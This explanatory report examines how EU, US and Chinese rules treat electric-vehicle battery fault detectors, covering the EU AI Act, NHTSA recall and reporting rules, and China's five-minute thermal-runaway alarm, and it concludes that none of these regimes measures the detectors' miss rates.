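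Under this definition, a detector that decides when a battery may charge fully is a safety component, but one that only helps a workshop order parts is not. The detector used by the truck operator who doubled the time between brake inspections is harder to classify. The provider sold it as a maintenance tool, so its intended purpose is unchanged, but its failure can now lead to a crash. The exception for dangerous failures seems to apply, though the provider may not know which inspections its customer has dropped.

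The word "failure" is also open to dispute. The truck detector in the earlier example was working as designed when it missed the failing coolant pump. A regulator could reasonably call that a failure of the detector, but a provider could answer that "failure" in the law means a breakdown.

For cars, though, the classification has little direct effect. The Act lists vehicle type-approval law in Section B of its Annex I, and only a few of its articles, on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws, apply to high-risk systems in products covered by that section. The manufacturer's battery detector therefore does not have to go through the Act's own conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament, duties for AI embedded as a safety component in other regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

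The Act can still affect vehicles indirectly, because the European Commission must take its high-risk requirements into account when writing certain type-approval rules. Those requirements cover the quality of training and test data and oblige providers to declare their system's accuracy. If the Commission carried them over, EU vehicle law would for the first time require something close to a miss rate. The choice of measure would matter, because a detector that never raises an alarm can still score very well on plain accuracy.

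### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, nobody has to approve a battery detector before a vehicle goes on sale, but NHTSA may test vehicles already on the market. The US standard for electric vehicles, FMVSS 305a, took effect on 20 March 2025, with later dates for compliance, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Among other things, it covers warnings for thermal events and for malfunctions in the controls that keep the battery safe. According to NHTSA, a companion regulation, Part 561, requires manufacturers to document how they reduce battery risks and to submit information for emergency crews.

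Auto Innovators (2024), the main US carmakers' association, supported documentation in place of tests, agreeing with NHTSA that no practical test existed for thermal runaway caused by an internal short circuit or for the malfunction warning. It asked NHTSA to keep the documentation requirement out of the safety standard and put it in a general regulation, where it ended up. The placement matters because a vehicle that violates a safety standard normally has to be recalled, while an inadequate document does not by itself make the vehicle non-compliant.

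The argument about tests is strong for a sudden internal short circuit, since nobody can create a realistic one on demand in a finished pack. It is weaker for a detector of slow faults, which manufacturers can test on old recordings. Volkswagen did this when it checked whether its software would have detected problems in three ID.4s before they failed. NHTSA could ask every manufacturer to do the same and report the number of recorded faults, the number detected in time and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Such a test is practical, though it would not cover faults that no manufacturer has recorded.

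### When the detector reveals a defect trend

A fleet detector can also put a manufacturer under a legal deadline. Suppose workshops open the flagged packs and confirm 90 defective packs in a batch of 20,000 cars and 360 in the other 980,000 cars. The batch's defect rate is about 12 times that of the rest, which points to a problem at the cell factory.

NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), known as Part 573, requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of determining that it is safety-related. An unexplained alarm does not start the five-day period, but US courts have held that a manufacturer cannot escape the duty to report by declining to reach its own conclusion.

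The report must include a chronology of the main events behind the decision, including the dates when the company received warranty claims, field reports and other information. If the server showed the cluster in March and the company decides in October, the chronology should show the seven-month gap. A manufacturer with a good detector therefore knows more, and has to account for more, than one that never looked. This creates a slightly perverse incentive not to look, although a company that doesn't is likely to discover the same defect later, after a series of fires.

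The manufacturer also has to explain how it chose the affected vehicles and how they differ from similar vehicles it excluded. Detector data can help identify the affected vehicles, but a selection based only on alarms would leave out those whose faults the detector missed. The manufacturer in this example should recall the whole batch of 20,000, not just the flagged cars.

A separate regulation, Part 579, requires early-warning reports that are meant to let NHTSA notice such trends itself. Each quarter, larger manufacturers report deaths, injuries and property damage claims, along with counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, sorted by vehicle and component. They must also report safety campaigns abroad on substantially similar vehicles, again within five working days of the decision.

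None of these categories clearly covers an automatic alarm on a server. A field report is a written communication from someone such as an employee or dealer about a problem with a vehicle. An engineer's email about a cluster of alarms would probably count, and a replaced pack would appear among the warranty claims. Alarms that nobody wrote about might not appear at all, however many there were.

### What a recall filing says about the remedy

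Part 573 requires a manufacturer to submit the test results that show a vehicle violates a safety standard. For the remedy, it requires only a description of the programme, the plan for reimbursing owners and the dates of the notification letters. The manufacturer does not have to report how many defective batteries the software finds, how many healthy ones it flags, or which vehicles the engineers tested it on.

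When Ford announced its second plug-in hybrid recall without a remedy, NHTSA told the company in *High Voltage Battery May Short Circuit* (2025) to file an amended report describing one. The completed report, which NHTSA published in July 2026, refers to "diagnostic checks to detect cell anomalies" but gives no detection figures. It met the formal reporting requirement, although Ford's earlier software had already missed faults in Europe.

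Follow-up reports on a recall also don't measure whether the remedy works. NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, which list how many vehicles dealers have repaired and how many they inspected and found not to need repair. For a software remedy, a car counts as repaired once it has the software, so a detector that missed every defect could reach a completion rate of 100%.

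NHTSA's stronger tools include investigating whether a remedy is adequate and demanding data from the manufacturer. If a repair isn't adequate within a reasonable time, the law entitles the owner to a replacement vehicle or a refund. NHTSA usually uses these powers after complaints or fires. If manufacturers had to file the detection rate with the first report, NHTSA could question a weak detector before owners start charging fully and parking indoors again.

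### China's five-minute alarm

China's mandatory battery standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (GB 38031-2025), applies from 1 July 2026 and has the most explicit alarm requirement of these regimes. After engineers trigger thermal runaway in one cell, the alarm must come within five minutes, and the pack must not catch fire or explode. In a whole-vehicle test, no smoke may enter the passenger compartment before the alarm or for five minutes after it. In a pack-only test, the manufacturer must explain in documents why smoke would not endanger the passengers.

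The committee's drafting notes, *《电动汽车用动力蓄电池安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, explain the choices. The industry had agreed to protect property as well as occupants, and by February 2024, 78% of the companies surveyed had the technology to prevent fire and explosion in this test. About 90% thought the car should raise an alarm after any cell went into thermal runaway, even if the runaway didn't spread. Engineers have to watch the pack for at least two hours and until every measured point is at or below 60 °C.

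By preventing the fire, the standard protects the house as well as the driver, whereas a five-minute warning alone would not protect the house. It also makes the battery less dependent on a detector, because if a pack really can contain the failure of any cell, a missed defect would ruin the battery without burning down the garage.

Meeting the alarm requirement is limited evidence that a detector works, even though the requirement specifies a precise number. One timely alarm from one tested pack shows, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 5%. Engineers also choose when the cell fails, and the failure produces far stronger signals than a slowly leaking cell does. The clause sets no limit on false alarms, so an oversensitive detector would pass.

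China also requires continuous monitoring. Since 2017, manufacturers have had to fit a data terminal to every new electric vehicle and run a platform that monitors the fleet. Public-service vehicles such as buses also send safety data to local government platforms, and the national platform can retrieve data from the manufacturers. More than nine in ten of the country's new-energy vehicles are connected, according to the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau, and owners receive a warning when important values become abnormal.

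The standard behind this monitoring, GB/T 32960, regulates communication. Code of China's *Technical specifications for remote service and management system for electric vehicles* (2025) lists connections, message structure, data formats and encryption as the subjects of Part 3. A car that sends correctly formatted data therefore complies even if it raises false alarms or catches fire without raising one.

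Still, China is best placed to measure missed faults, because its platforms can hold the data that Ford lacked for most of its vented cars. Officials could look up the alarm history of every car that caught fire. If 60 of 100 burned cars had raised an alarm in the previous week, and 5% of healthy cars raise one in any week, the alarms would have given real warning of about 58% of the fires, after allowing for coincidental alarms. A regulator could repeat the calculation by manufacturer, climate and battery age, which no European or US authority can do with the data it routinely receives.

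Two drafts by the China Society of Automotive Engineers (CSAE) move in this direction, though its standards are voluntary. *电动汽车用动力蓄电池运行安全风险评估方法* (2025) gives a method for assessing the risk of batteries in use from cloud data and workshop measurements. *电动客车用动力蓄电池安全风险车端处置要求* (2025) covers what an electric bus should do after a battery fault alarm or an early warning. It makes the reaction part of the safety function, like the charge cap in the battery example.

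### The evidence each rule collects

| Rule | Who checks, and when | What the manufacturer supplies | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN R100 | Authority, before sale | Warning triggers, propagation test or risk analysis | How many defects does the car find days earlier? |
| UN R156 | Authority, before updates and in regular audits | Update process and records | Which faults does the new version miss that the old one caught? |
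| UN R157 and R171 | Authority, before sale and in service | Safety analysis and incident reports | How often does self-monitoring miss a fault? |
| EU AI Act | Mostly left to vehicle law | Little directly | Which accuracy measure would vehicle law accept? |
| US FMVSS 305a and Part 561 | NHTSA, after sale | Certification and risk documents | What share of internal short circuits does the car detect? |
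| US Part 573 | NHTSA, after a defect | Chronology, description of the remedy, completion counts | Does the remedy find the defective vehicles? |
| China GB 38031 | Testing body, before sale | Propagation test with an alarm in five minutes | How does the alarm perform on natural defects and healthy cars? |
| China GB/T 32960 | Monitoring platforms, in service | Vehicle data and alarms | How many fires had a useful alarm beforehand? |

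None of these rules addresses whether a detector works equally well on every vehicle. Type approval assumes that a sample represents its type, and production checks then make sure that later cars have the same parts and software. That reasoning works for a bumper but not for an anomaly score, because under a shared threshold the detector can miss far more faults on one car than on another with identical parts and software. Both cars would conform to the approved type, but the miss rate measured on one would be wrong for the other. A ten-year-old battery in a cold climate differs even more from the new one tested in the laboratory.

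Under the current rules, a manufacturer can already include its coverage figures, broken down by vehicle group, in the risk analysis for R100 or the documents for Part 561. It can also add them to the remedy description in a recall report, which NHTSA publishes. Publishing the figures carries a commercial risk, because anyone could then compare later fires with the stated miss rate. Manufacturers are unlikely to take that risk alone, which is a good argument for requiring the figures from all of them.
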